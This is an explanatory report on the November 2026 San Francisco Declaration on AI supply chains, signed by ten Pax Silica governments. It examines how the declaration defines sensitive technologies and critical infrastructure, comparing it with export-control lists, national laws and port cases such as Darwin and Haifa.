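# The November 2026 San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains and what it commits its signatories to

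## How the declaration came about and who signed it

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is a joint statement by ten governments on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind artificial intelligence. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on 15 November 2026 at the Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, convened the retreat. Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on AI and supply-chain security, was then eleven months old.

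*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, summarises the declaration from the State Department's press release, so its account is second-hand. According to the report, the governments define two kinds of asset they want to protect, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and propose five working groups to coordinate the protection. They use the term "Super Intelligence" where most people would write "AI", though according to a footnote some of them reportedly read it as "artificial intelligence".

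ANI's list of signatories matches those in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and in the State Department photo caption in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration does not name China. In the Indian press, Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* both present the signing in the context of the rivalry between the United States and China.

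### From ore to a running data centre

The AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run AI systems. When Pax Silica began, the State Department described the chain as running from minerals and energy through manufacturing and semiconductors to AI infrastructure and logistics, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Semiconductors are the materials used to make chips, and the word often means the chips themselves.

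The chain starts in mines, because chips are mostly silicon, which producers extract from quartz. Quartz is a form of silica, which gives the Pax Silica initiative the second half of its name; the first half alludes to the Pax Romana. Chips and the equipment around them also need smaller amounts of other materials, such as gallium and the rare earths. A refinery, which may well be in a different country from the mine, has to separate and purify the materials in the ore before they are much use to a chip-maker. Inc.'s *With Pax Silica, American startups are key to the U.S. plan* singles out Australia among the initiative's members for its minerals. Silicon for chips has to be extremely pure. Specialised firms melt it, grow it into a single large crystal and slice the crystal into thin discs called wafers.

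Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design the circuit with specialised software and produce a set of files. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the files to a manufacturer.

That manufacturer needs lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit onto the wafer. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes the Dutch company ASML as the bottleneck in lithography machinery, and *America's next top alliance*, from the newsletter International Intrigue, lists the Netherlands as the country that dominates the technology. The stock of such tools tightly limits output. In *What will computer chips look like in 2045?* (Patel, 2026), an account of a visit to Intel's most advanced factory, Intel's chief technology officer says that with all the chip-making tools now in the world, Intel could only double production of leading-edge wafers. The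 computing power available for AI, meanwhile, has roughly tripled each year for a decade.

In the factory, workers and machines repeatedly print, etch and coat each wafer to build up the circuit in layers. Taiwan dominates this stage for advanced chips, according to Decode39's *Undersecretary Helberg explains Pax Silica and the Indo-Pacific AI play*. Other plants cut the finished wafer into separate chips, test them and package them with memory, of which South Korea is a leading producer. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, which travel by air or sea to wherever the customer is building, so ports and customs offices are also part of the supply chain. Inc. lists Singapore's automated ports as that country's contribution.

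The chain ends at the data centre, a building full of servers that needs a lot of electricity, a cooling system and fibre-optic cables. Developers need data centres to train AI models and offer them to users. The governments in Pax Silica count these last layers as part of the chain too. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, their founding text of December 2025, lists software applications and the most advanced AI models alongside minerals refining, energy and transport.

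This journey is also why governments coordinate, since the know-how to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it can be in three different countries. One government may therefore depend on another to solve its problem. A ban by the designers' country on selling a chip to a certain buyer does little if the port country lets a middleman reload the crate and send it on. The designers' government can also do little on its own if another state cuts off a metal that the factory needs.

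By this reasoning, the list of signatories has two conspicuous gaps, since neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan signed in San Francisco. The ten governments can agree among themselves on minerals, design, memory, ports and power, but they depend on the Netherlands for chip-printing machines and on Taiwan for most advanced chip manufacturing.

### Pax Silica from December 2025 to November 2026

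Helberg, a former Google executive, opened the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed the founding declaration there: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the page for a talk Helberg gave in January, lists the same seven, as does *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank.

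Many sources list more signers. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* puts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the December signers, and the Elcano Royal Institute counts nine founding members. Both appear to have confused attending with signing. The Emirates signed in the weeks after the launch, and the Netherlands did not sign until June 2026. Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) attended the launch as guests.

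An earlier US-led group for critical minerals, the Minerals Security Partnership, was still active when Pax Silica began, according to NE Global. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the choice of members as new. Earlier American efforts, it says, formed a separate inner circle of countries for each link of the supply chain, whereas Pax Silica seems to select countries for what they can do. In International Intrigue's reading, the White House wants China to depend on American chips, while Helberg wants to end everyone else's dependence on China for the materials that go into them.

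Membership then grew quickly:

| Date | What happened | Signatories of the founding declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Launch summit in Washington | 7 |
| By late January 2026 | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates join | 9 |
| 20 February 2026 | India signs | at least 10 |
| 25 June 2026 | Second summit, with nine or ten newcomers | 22 |
| August 2026 | Count by ITIF | 25 |

The date of India's signature comes from *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026), a report by the Indian public broadcaster News On AIR, and the total of 22 comes from Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The number of new signatories in June is less certain. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau announced nine at the summit, and Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica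 AI partnership* (2026) lists them as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. The policy database Digital Policy Alert gives ten for the same day. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) also gives ten, but for the whole week, so perhaps one government signed slightly before or after the others. The European Commission signed for the EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

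The June summit, at the US Institute of Peace in Washington, also produced a separate document on how governments should treat AI at home, which is easy to confuse with the founding declaration. Helberg called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity, and ITIF calls it the AI Opportunity Statement. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," Helberg said in presenting it, and MLex summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Landau said at the summit that it had more than 20 supporters. The State Department listed nearly three dozen the next day, and ITIF puts the total at 35. Only 25 governments had signed the founding declaration by August, so at least ten must have endorsed the statement on AI policy without joining the group on supply chains.

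American officials were already emphasizing security that day. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quoted Helberg describing a world in which "the chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports, become the battlefield". Landau presented the scattered supply chain as a strength. "No single nation holds every link in these technologies' supply chains," he said, and he argued that no command economy could match the partners' combined capabilities.

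Five months later, ten countries, fewer than half of the members, signed in San Francisco. All seven countries from the launch signed, as did Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had joined the founding declaration soon after the launch, by 20 February. The name "Founders Retreat" was therefore fairly accurate. None of the governments that Landau welcomed in June signed, so the new declaration does not include the European Union or any of its member states.

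### The founding declaration beside the San Francisco text

The founding declaration is a little over a page of statements that begin "we recognize", "we believe" or "we encourage". Much of the San Francisco text repeats it. The table compares the Lithuanian government's posted copy of the founding declaration with ANI's account of the San Francisco text, so the right-hand column is mostly ANI's paraphrase.

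| Subject | Founding declaration, December 2025 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | Reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable partners | Reduce excessive dependencies through diversified and trusted supply chains |
| Unfair competition | Address non-market practices, overcapacity and dumping | Address non-market policies and practices, economic coercion and supply disruption |
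| Enforcement | Cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" against "undue access, influence, or control" | Enforce national policies against undue access, influence or control more strongly |
| Sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure | Both terms, with no definition | A definition of each |
| Organisation | None | Five proposed working groups |
| Name of the technology | Artificial intelligence | Super Intelligence |

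"Non-market practices" is the diplomatic term for subsidies, dumping and similar state measures, and governments usually apply it to China. Economic coercion means using trade or supply as a threat to change another country's policy. The explicit mention of coercion is an addition, but the State Department had already spoken of "coercive dependencies" at the launch.

The row on enforcement matters most for understanding what the signatories have taken on. In December 2025 they had already recognised the importance of cooperating to protect "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure", but they had not explained what either term covered, so a government could read them as widely or as narrowly as it liked. In San Francisco ten of them agreed on a description of each. The promise itself is largely unchanged and still concerns each country's own policies. If the text does call for "stronger"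 enforcement, it goes further than the founding declaration, which mentioned only cooperation, but the adjective may be ANI's and not the signatories'.

The founding declaration exists in two versions. The one NE Global printed at the time of the launch is more sharply worded than the Lithuanian copy. It opens with a tribute to President Trump's economic diplomacy, and it refers to "coercive dependencies" and "state-backed overcapacity" where the Lithuanian copy has "excessive" dependencies and plain overcapacity. It also calls for protecting technology and infrastructure from "countries or entities of concern" and for the partners to build "only" trusted information networks. The Lithuanian copy does not contain the tribute, the reference to countries of concern or the word "only".

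It is not clear when the wording changed or which version the seven governments had before them on 12 December. The edits removed the phrases that pointed most plainly at an adversary, which made the text easier to sign for a government that trades heavily with China. The San Francisco Declaration follows the milder version at least in using the phrase "excessive dependencies". But ANI reports that the signatories want to keep sensitive technologies from "hostile actors", which again implies an adversary without naming one.

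The State Department presents the new document as a move from principle to practice, in which the coalition "cements its shared principles into a working partnership with a common baseline". The baseline is presumably the pair of definitions. The partnership would have to come from the working groups, which in November the ten governments had only proposed to set up.

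## What counts as a sensitive technology, and whether there is a joint list

Governments already restrict who can get certain technologies through export controls, which are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. These laws normally rely on a control list, which itemises what they cover and usually gives technical thresholds. In San Francisco, the ten governments described the technologies they want to protect but, by all accounts so far, did not list them.

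### The definition and its two parts

Times of Oman carries ANI's paraphrase of the definition. Under one part of it, goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities can qualify only if they are essential to the supply chains of Super Intelligence (SI), meaning AI.

The other part is a harm test. A technology meets it if losing the technology to an adversary through theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" could give someone a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or pose risks to national and economic security.

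ANI writes that sensitive technologies "include" those that meet the harm test. Taken literally, this means that technologies meeting the test are only examples, and anything essential to AI, such as the gravel under a data centre, could count even if its loss hurt nobody. It makes more sense to require that a technology be essential to AI and that its loss cause harm, though only the signatories' exact wording can confirm this.

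The definition also extends far up the supply chain. According to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report that the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) took from the news site Guancha, it covers software, materials and technical knowledge, as well as the components, raw materials and means of manufacture needed to produce them. The word "essential" is the only limit on how far this extends, so a chip can count, as can the machine that makes it, and perhaps the machine's mirrors and the tools that polish them.

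Several terms in the harm test are also loose. A transfer is "illicit" only if some law already forbids it, so this part of the definition relies on national lists instead of harmonising them. "Acquisition" is much wider, since a hostile buyer can legally order a technology from a catalogue or buy the company that makes it. "Hostile actors" is not tied to a legal term, whereas the version of the founding declaration that NE Global printed referred to "countries or entities of concern", which resembles "foreign entity of concern", a defined term in American law.

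The last kind of damage, risk to national and economic security, is the vaguest. A military advantage has to be "significant" and economic leverage has to be "undue", but ANI reports no similar threshold for these risks. Without one, the definition could cover almost any valuable technology, since its theft would pose some risk to someone's economic security.

### Criteria, but no list

ANI also reports that the declaration outlines a "common framework for identifying" sensitive technologies. Such a framework is a method, and the ten governments could each apply it without comparing results or naming the technologies together.

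The Chinese report is more definite. It refers directly to the final text on the State Department's website and concludes that the declaration mainly sets out principles and working arrangements and has not yet produced a unified control list. This is fairly good evidence that there is no joint list, because the report's source, Guancha, presents the declaration as aimed at China and would have had every reason to report a joint blacklist. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) supports this conclusion, reporting that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

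None of these accounts mentions a promise by the governments to draw up a list, so the word "yet" in the Chinese report is a guess about the future. One of the five proposed working groups would deal with SI security and resilience and would be the natural place to write a list, but Bureaucracy Times, which links to the official text, finds that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. So far, the declaration appears to contain criteria but no list.

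### How a real control list works

Most of the signatories already share a list through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated export controls since 1996. The list covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and members agree on it by consensus. Each member then writes the list into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States are members. Israel and Singapore are not, but they base their own lists largely on Wassenaar's.

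Entry 3.B.1.f deals with lithography machines. The 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and test equipment. (Other letters stand for finished systems and components, materials, software and technology, so Wassenaar covers much the same kinds of thing as the San Francisco definition.) The entry covers a machine that exposes wafers with light if it meets either of two conditions:

- its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or
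- it can print features of 45 nanometres or less.

Manufacturers could argue endlessly about what a machine "can print", so the entry includes a formula:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres, so it meets the wavelength condition and its exporter needs a licence. An advanced machine of the previous type uses light of exactly 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35. The formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so this machine falls just outside the entry. Chip-makers can still print much finer features with it by exposing the same wafer several times. The Dutch government closed part of this gap with a national rule in 2023.

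Such an entry lets exporters and customs officers apply the control without having to assess the military balance in Asia. The exporter checks the wavelength and aperture in the machine's data sheet against the entry and applies for a licence if the machine is listed. The customs officer compares the shipping documents with the licence.

Suppose an exporter has only the San Francisco criteria to decide whether a crate of vacuum pumps, of a kind that chip factories use, is sensitive. The exporter would have to judge whether the pumps are essential to AI supply chains, whether the buyer is hostile or might resell to someone who is, and whether the resulting advantage would be significant. Two honest exporters could easily disagree, and so could customs officers in Singapore and Dubai. The State Department wants to fund a system, starting in Panama, that would combine cargo manifests and customs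 declarations to assess sensitive shipments, according to Bureaucracy Times. Such software would not solve the problem, because its programmers would also need to know which shipments are sensitive.

In the United States, a deliberate breach of export-control law can bring up to twenty years in prison, and a court cannot fairly imprison someone for misjudging what counts as "undue economic leverage".

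Criteria work in other parts of the law, where officials decide case by case. The clearest example is investment screening, which lets a government review or block foreign purchases on security grounds. British ministers can examine a takeover if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security, and they have time, lawyers and intelligence reports to help them decide. Many export-control laws also contain a catch-all clause for unlisted items, which typically applies when the exporter knows, or has been warned by officials, that the buyer wants the item for something like a chemical weapon. The San Francisco definition looks more like these tests than like a control list. It could guide a ministry, but somebody would still have to turn it into rules that customs officers could apply.

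### Five test cases

An EUV lithography machine is one of the clearest examples of a sensitive technology under the definition. It is a manufacturing capability, nobody can make the most advanced AI chips at scale without it or something equivalent, and a hostile state would gain a great deal by getting one and learning to copy it. But Wassenaar's list already covers the machine, and the country that exports it, the Netherlands, was not among the ten signatories. If the definition adds anything here, it does so by including "components" and "production inputs" such as mirrors, lasers and spare parts, some of which come from firms that have never considered themselves part of the AI industry.

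Theft of know-how is harder to identify. Suppose an engineer who has spent ten years improving the yield of a memory-chip factory accepts a job with a competitor. The definition covers knowledge, and the harm test depends on what *could* happen, so what she knows is a sensitive technology even before she leaves. Taking the factory's process files would be theft, but if she takes only her experience, it is hard to say what anyone has stolen, and most legal systems let people take their general skills to a new job.

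Wassenaar handles this by tying know-how to listed products. It controls the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, including information passed on through training or working knowledge. National laws go further in places:

- American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.
- Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.
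- South Korea keeps a separate list of "national core technologies", and in 2023 its prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with using stolen plans to try to copy a chip factory in China.

All of these rules specify whose knowledge they cover, what that knowledge is about, and where it is going. The San Francisco definition gives only the broad category, so the engineer cannot determine from it whether she may take the job.

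The rare earths are 17 metals that occur together in ore and are difficult to separate. They are used in magnets, polishing powders and other products for the electronics industry. They plainly fit the list of kinds as "materials", but they fit the harm test badly, because it concerns what happens when a hostile actor obtains something, and the signatories worry that they themselves will be unable to obtain rare earths. China, the leading producer, has put seven of the metals on its own control list, and its exporters have needed licences for them since April 2025.

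The definition covers the plant that separates the metals, and the know-how for running it, more easily than it covers the finished material. If a hostile buyer took over one of the few plants outside China, it could gain the sort of economic leverage that the test describes. Australia faced a similar question in 2009, when a Chinese state company tried to buy a majority of Lynas, an Australian firm developing a rare-earth mine and a separation plant. Australian officials asked the company to settle for less than half, and it withdrew. The declaration deals with the shortage of the material itself under a different heading, the reduction of excessive dependencies.

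"Older-generation chips" can mean two things. One is the cheap, ordinary chip that manages power in a car, a washing machine or a server. An AI server will not run without such chips, so they are arguably essential components. They also have some military value, since Ukrainian investigators have found ordinary Western chips in Russian missiles. On a generous reading, they meet both parts of the definition. But factories make them by the billion and distributors sell them everywhere, so trying to protect them all would be hopeless. Most people would say the advantage they give is not "significant", and excluding them from the definition depends heavily on that word.

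The term can also cover last year's AI chip. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the United States concentrates on the technological frontier in Pax Silica and keeps markets open for earlier generations. Sales of earlier chips help Nvidia pay for the next design, which helps maintain an 18-month "moving gap" over China. On this view, a chip stops being sensitive after a time. The harm test can accommodate that quite well, because a chip gives less of an advantage as better ones appear, whereas a fixed number on a list stays the same until somebody changes it.

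The last case is an AI model whose weights are already public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Such a model is software, and it might be very useful to a hostile army. It can't be stolen, because its developer gives it away, and downloading it is not illicit. That leaves only "acquisition by hostile actors", which has presumably happened already. The definition might therefore still cover the model, even though no government can now protect it.

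Control lists generally avoid this result by leaving out what is already public. Wassenaar exempts software and technology in the public domain. In January 2025 the Biden administration published an export-control framework for AI that covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the framework that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

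Closed models are different. The National reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made the AI developer Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says the department feared that someone might compromise the models and misuse them. That fear fits the harm test well, but the order concerned people who used the models over the internet and never received the weights. It is not obvious that access to a service counts as goods, software or knowledge.

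It also applied to every foreigner, including citizens of countries that had joined Pax Silica. Asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition rested on that understanding. A partner government might reasonably conclude that agreeing on which technologies are sensitive does not guarantee its citizens access to them.

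### Are the definitions too broad?

Euronews, as relayed by 凤凰网, reports that while the EU was still deciding whether to sign, some member states found the American concepts of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure too broad and asked for clearer, more objective criteria. They feared that vague terms would give Washington too much discretion, and that it would then press its allies to adopt new technology restrictions in the name of supply-chain security.

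The five cases support the complaint that the term "sensitive technologies" is too broad. Ordinary power chips and public model weights can both qualify, and a government could sensibly do little about either.

The Chinese report traces the European worry to the Biden administration's framework of January 2025, which also sorted countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips. The framework put some EU members in a less favoured group, so Poland faced limits that Germany did not, and the EU worried about the effect on its single market. This precedent is slightly awkward for the objectors, because the framework's country groups, numerical thresholds and quotas were already objective in the sense that anyone could check them. The problem for the Europeans was that Washington had written it alone, so clearer criteria would help them only if they also had a say in setting them.

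One argument for a loose definition is that technology changes faster than fixed lists. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that combined high computing performance with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced the rate on its A100 chip to 400 and legally sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The American government took a year to rewrite the rule. Updating the Wassenaar list can take even longer, because changes require consensus and Russia is a member. A definition based on harm would have covered the A800 from the day it went on sale.

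They can also reply that a broad definition requires very little of a signatory, because each government still applies its own law. ANI's account refers to stronger enforcement of national policies, and the founding declaration refers to "our respective policies". If Japan considers a chemical sensitive and the United Arab Emirates does not, the definition does not make either change its licensing rules.

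This is a good answer to the fear of being bound, but it undercuts the reason for having a common definition. If the Emirates may ignore what Japan considers sensitive, a middleman can ship the Japanese chemical through Dubai, the sort of leak the ten governments want to stop. It also doesn't address political pressure. An American official who wants a partner to block a sale can now point to a definition the partner has signed, and a broader definition covers more sales.

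The argument about speed is stronger, but it applies only to fixed lists, and the EU members reportedly asked for objective criteria. Wassenaar uses both a list and criteria for what goes on it. Before its members add a dual-use item, they are supposed to consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the group, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can write a "clear and objective specification" of it. Criteria like these would exclude public model weights at once and most ordinary chips soon after, and they would not go out of date when Nvidia released a new product. The ten governments could add them to the definition without making it less flexible.

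Governments can also agree on a joint list quickly. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up a common list of items that Russia needed for its weapons, and they revised it as the war went on. By 2024 the list had 50 entries, including ordinary integrated circuits, each identified by the six-digit code that customs officers around the world use.

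## What counts as critical infrastructure, from ports to power grids

The other thing the ten governments defined in San Francisco is critical infrastructure, the physical and digital systems that support SI supply chains and essential services. ANI's paraphrase in Times of Oman lists the following:

- ports and terminals
- transportation networks
- communications and logistics systems
- information and communications technology (ICT)
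- energy networks
- digital platforms for coordination and management

A system meets the harm test if its disruption, degradation or hostile control, or the unauthorised exposure of data flowing through it, could significantly harm the participating countries' economic functions and essential services.

Radar Digital describes the infrastructure as "necessary for the operation of these chains", which is narrower than ANI's "supporting", since many roads support a chip factory but few are necessary to it. Radar Digital also leaves out essential services, which ANI includes. ANI joins AI supply chains and essential services with "and", so its definition could cover systems that support either one or only those that support both. The first reading is much broader and covers, for example, the power line to a rural hospital. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European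 resistance* (2026) reported three days before the signing that EU governments had complained about vague definitions, and that complaint applies here too.

None of these accounts names data centres, which presumably count as ICT infrastructure. 凤凰网 takes the energy systems to include the facilities that power data centres. Water is also missing. Chip factories need large amounts of very pure water, and many data centres evaporate water to cool their servers. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, chip-makers hired tanker trucks to bring water to their factories. The omission does no harm if the list only gives examples, but a government that took it as complete would protect a factory's electricity but not its water supply.

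### Protection against failure

The governments want to stop sensitive technologies from leaving and infrastructure from failing or coming under hostile control. A company whose chip design has been copied still has the design, and the harm lies in what the thief can now do with it. When a power grid fails, the harm falls on the people who relied on it, even if nobody gains anything.

Only hostile control requires an adversary. ANI's account doesn't specify a cause for disruption or degradation, so a storm or a badly maintained transformer could qualify as easily as a cyberattack. Exposure of data is the closest to technology theft, because data leaves the system.

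The two categories also call for different tools. Export controls can keep a lithography machine in the country, but they can't protect a substation. Governments protect infrastructure mostly by making operators maintain it, defend it against hackers and keep spare capacity, and by screening prospective buyers. Some things need both kinds of protection, such as the software that runs a power grid, which a rival could copy and an attacker could use to black out a city.

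The harm test also seems to depend on where the harm falls rather than where the infrastructure is. A port in Taiwan, which did not sign, could qualify if its closure would hurt Japan and the United States. The State Department's planned cargo-verification project in Panama, reported by Bureaucracy Times, would also begin outside the ten countries.

### Energy networks

A power failure can reach AI production in the factories that make chips or in the data centres that run them.

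Chip factories are very vulnerable to interruptions. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months, many in vacuum chambers or at carefully controlled temperatures, and a power cut can ruin whatever is in the machines. On 15 June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes in Yokkaichi, Japan, where Western Digital and Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) jointly ran a group of factories making flash memory, which data centres use for storage. Western Digital estimated that it would lose about six exabytes of memory, enough for six million one-terabyte drives, and expected to be back to normal by mid-July.

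Data centres cope better with a short power outage. Batteries keep the servers running until diesel generators start, and developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so a crash erases only the work done since the last save. A long outage is harder because the generators need regular fuel deliveries.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The 2024 figure is equivalent to a constant 47 gigawatts, so a single one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use about 2% of that total. With so much demand in one place, a local fault could cut off a noticeable share of a developer's computing power.

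Data centres can also endanger the grid. On 10 July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, led about 60 of them to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to reduce generation to keep the voltage from rising too high. The definition treats energy networks as something AI depends on, but a government that wants to prevent disruption would also have to regulate how data centres disconnect from the grid.

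Many developers have the more basic problem of getting a grid connection at all. The same International Energy Agency study estimated that grid bottlenecks could delay around a fifth of planned data-centre projects. The harm test does not obviously cover these delays, since an unbuilt power line cannot be disrupted or degraded.

It is also unclear how ten governments could coordinate on electricity. Of the signatories, only Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are on the same regional grid, so Japan, for example, cannot send electricity to Australia in an emergency. The signatories could warn one another about cyberattacks or share spare transformers, since new ones can take years to arrive. They could also protect shipments of liquefied natural gas, which Japan, South Korea and India all buy from Qatar, but that is mostly a matter of transport.

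### Transport

Advanced chips are light and valuable, so they usually travel by air. Ships carry the ore and chemicals used at the start of the supply chain, and much of the heavy equipment a data centre needs, such as transformers that can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Closing a port would therefore be more likely to delay the construction of a data centre than the delivery of its chips.

Ports can close suddenly. Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge fell into the river and cut off the harbour's 17 terminals, according to Global Security Review. Salvage crews took until June to reopen the whole channel. The closure probably cost AI companies little, because Baltimore mainly handles cars, machinery and coal, and other east coast ports took over much of its traffic. Closing a port with no nearby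 alternatives would be a bigger problem.

A fault in the power grid can also close an airport. On 21 March 2025, a fire at an electrical substation shut London's Heathrow airport for most of the day and disrupted more than 1,300 flights. Heathrow also handles much of Britain's air freight. Britain's grid operator later traced the fire to a component that moisture had probably damaged. Engineers had found signs of the moisture in 2018, but nobody had acted on them.

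American investigators traced the *Dali*'s loss of power to a loose wire. Both accidents count as disruption under the San Francisco definition. Vigilance against hostile actors would not have prevented either, but inspectors and maintenance budgets might have. ANI's account of the declaration is mostly about coercion, trusted partners and undue control, which suggests that the signatories had adversaries in mind when they wrote the definition, even though it also covers accidents.

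### Australian and American law

Many signatories already have laws on critical infrastructure or official lists of what it includes. Australia's main law is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The United States defines the term briefly in a statute and lists the sectors in presidential directives.

| | San Francisco Declaration (ANI's account) | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
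| Coverage | Systems that support SI supply chains and essential services | 11 sectors, including energy, transport, water and data storage | 16 sectors, including energy, transport, water and information technology |
| How to tell whether an asset is covered | General categories | Named ports and numerical thresholds, such as 30 megawatts for many power stations | Federal agencies identify assets within each sector |
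| Main concern | Disruption, degradation, hostile control, exposure of data | Threats to an asset's operation, including those from its owners | "Incapacity or destruction" with a debilitating effect on the country |
| Duties on operators | None reported | Depending on the asset, registering owners, managing risks and reporting serious cyber incidents within 12 hours | Vary by sector, and many are voluntary |

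The Australian law is much more precise. The manager of a power station can tell from its capacity whether the Act applies. The law also lets the responsible minister order an owner to do something or stop doing it, if the security service has made an adverse assessment of the owner and negotiation and other regulations have failed.

The declaration adds almost nothing domestically for Australia. It adds slightly more to the American definition, which covers infrastructure that stops working but does not mention a working port under the wrong management. But the United States handles that risk separately, through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases.

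The declaration does add an interest in other countries' infrastructure. An Australian minister has no power over a terminal in Israel, and neither country's list covers the other's ports. The governments agreed in San Francisco that they all have a stake in these ports. Helberg told the *Financial Times*, according to 凤凰网, that the declaration matters because the participants agreed to treat the security of these technologies and infrastructure as a shared responsibility. An American or Japanese official can now cite that agreement when asking Australia about a port.

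### Darwin and Haifa

American officials were already asking about the port of Darwin, on Australia's north coast. In 2015 the government of the Northern Territory leased it for 99 years to Landbridge, a private Chinese company, for about 506 million Australian dollars. At the time, a state or territory could make such a deal with a private buyer without federal approval. The federal government closed that gap the following year. A federal review in 2023 found no need to cancel the lease, but before the 2025 election both main parties promised to return the port to Australian control.

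In September 2026 a visiting bipartisan delegation from the US Congress pressed senior Australian ministers to speed this up, according to Global Times' *US pressure over Chinese firm's Darwin Port lease* (2026). The newspaper, which is owned by the Chinese state, cites a Chinese expert who argues that ending the lease early would damage Australia's reputation as a safe place to invest. On 19 November, four days after Australia signed the declaration, Cedar News' *Government, Landbridge rift over Darwin Port deepens as dispute action looms* (2026) reported that the disagreement between the government and Landbridge was growing.

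Haifa, in northern Israel, has two commercial container ports side by side. Shanghai International Port Group, which the city government of Shanghai controls, has run the newer Bay terminal since 2021 under a 25-year concession. A group led by the Indian company Adani bought the older port in 2023. American officials objected to the Chinese operator for years, partly because US warships visit Haifa.

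Neither Darwin nor Haifa is an obvious part of the AI supply chain. Darwin is a small port that ships a lot of cattle and minerals, and Israel's chips mostly leave by air. The case for Haifa is stronger, since Israel imports nearly all its heavy goods by sea, including equipment for its chip factories and data centres. Darwin's importance is largely military, because US Marines train nearby for part of each year. It qualifies most easily under "essential services", since the region depends on it for fuel. If the definition covers only what AI supply chains need, Darwin may well fall outside it.

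### Does "hostile control" cover ownership alone?

Landbridge has a lease on its port and the Shanghai company has a concession, while the land remains publicly owned. But both Chinese companies decide how their ports run from day to day, which matters more than who owns the land. The rules CFIUS applies define control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". By that standard, both companies have control.

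A company can also own part of a port terminal without controlling it. In 2023 Germany let the Chinese state shipping company COSCO buy just under 25% of a container terminal in Hamburg, on terms that gave it no say in management. Ownership alone therefore should not count as hostile control, if "control" has its ordinary meaning.

"Hostile" is harder to interpret, because it could describe the company or what it does. If it describes the company, and every firm with ties to the Chinese state is hostile, then Haifa's Bay terminal has been under hostile control since it opened. The same reading could cover terminals in the United States. Chinese companies wholly or partly own terminal leases or operating concessions in seven countries of the western hemisphere, including the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington. The US government has dealt with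 these cases individually. It made COSCO give up a large terminal in Long Beach, California, after a takeover in 2018, but it has let Chinese firms keep stakes in other American terminals.

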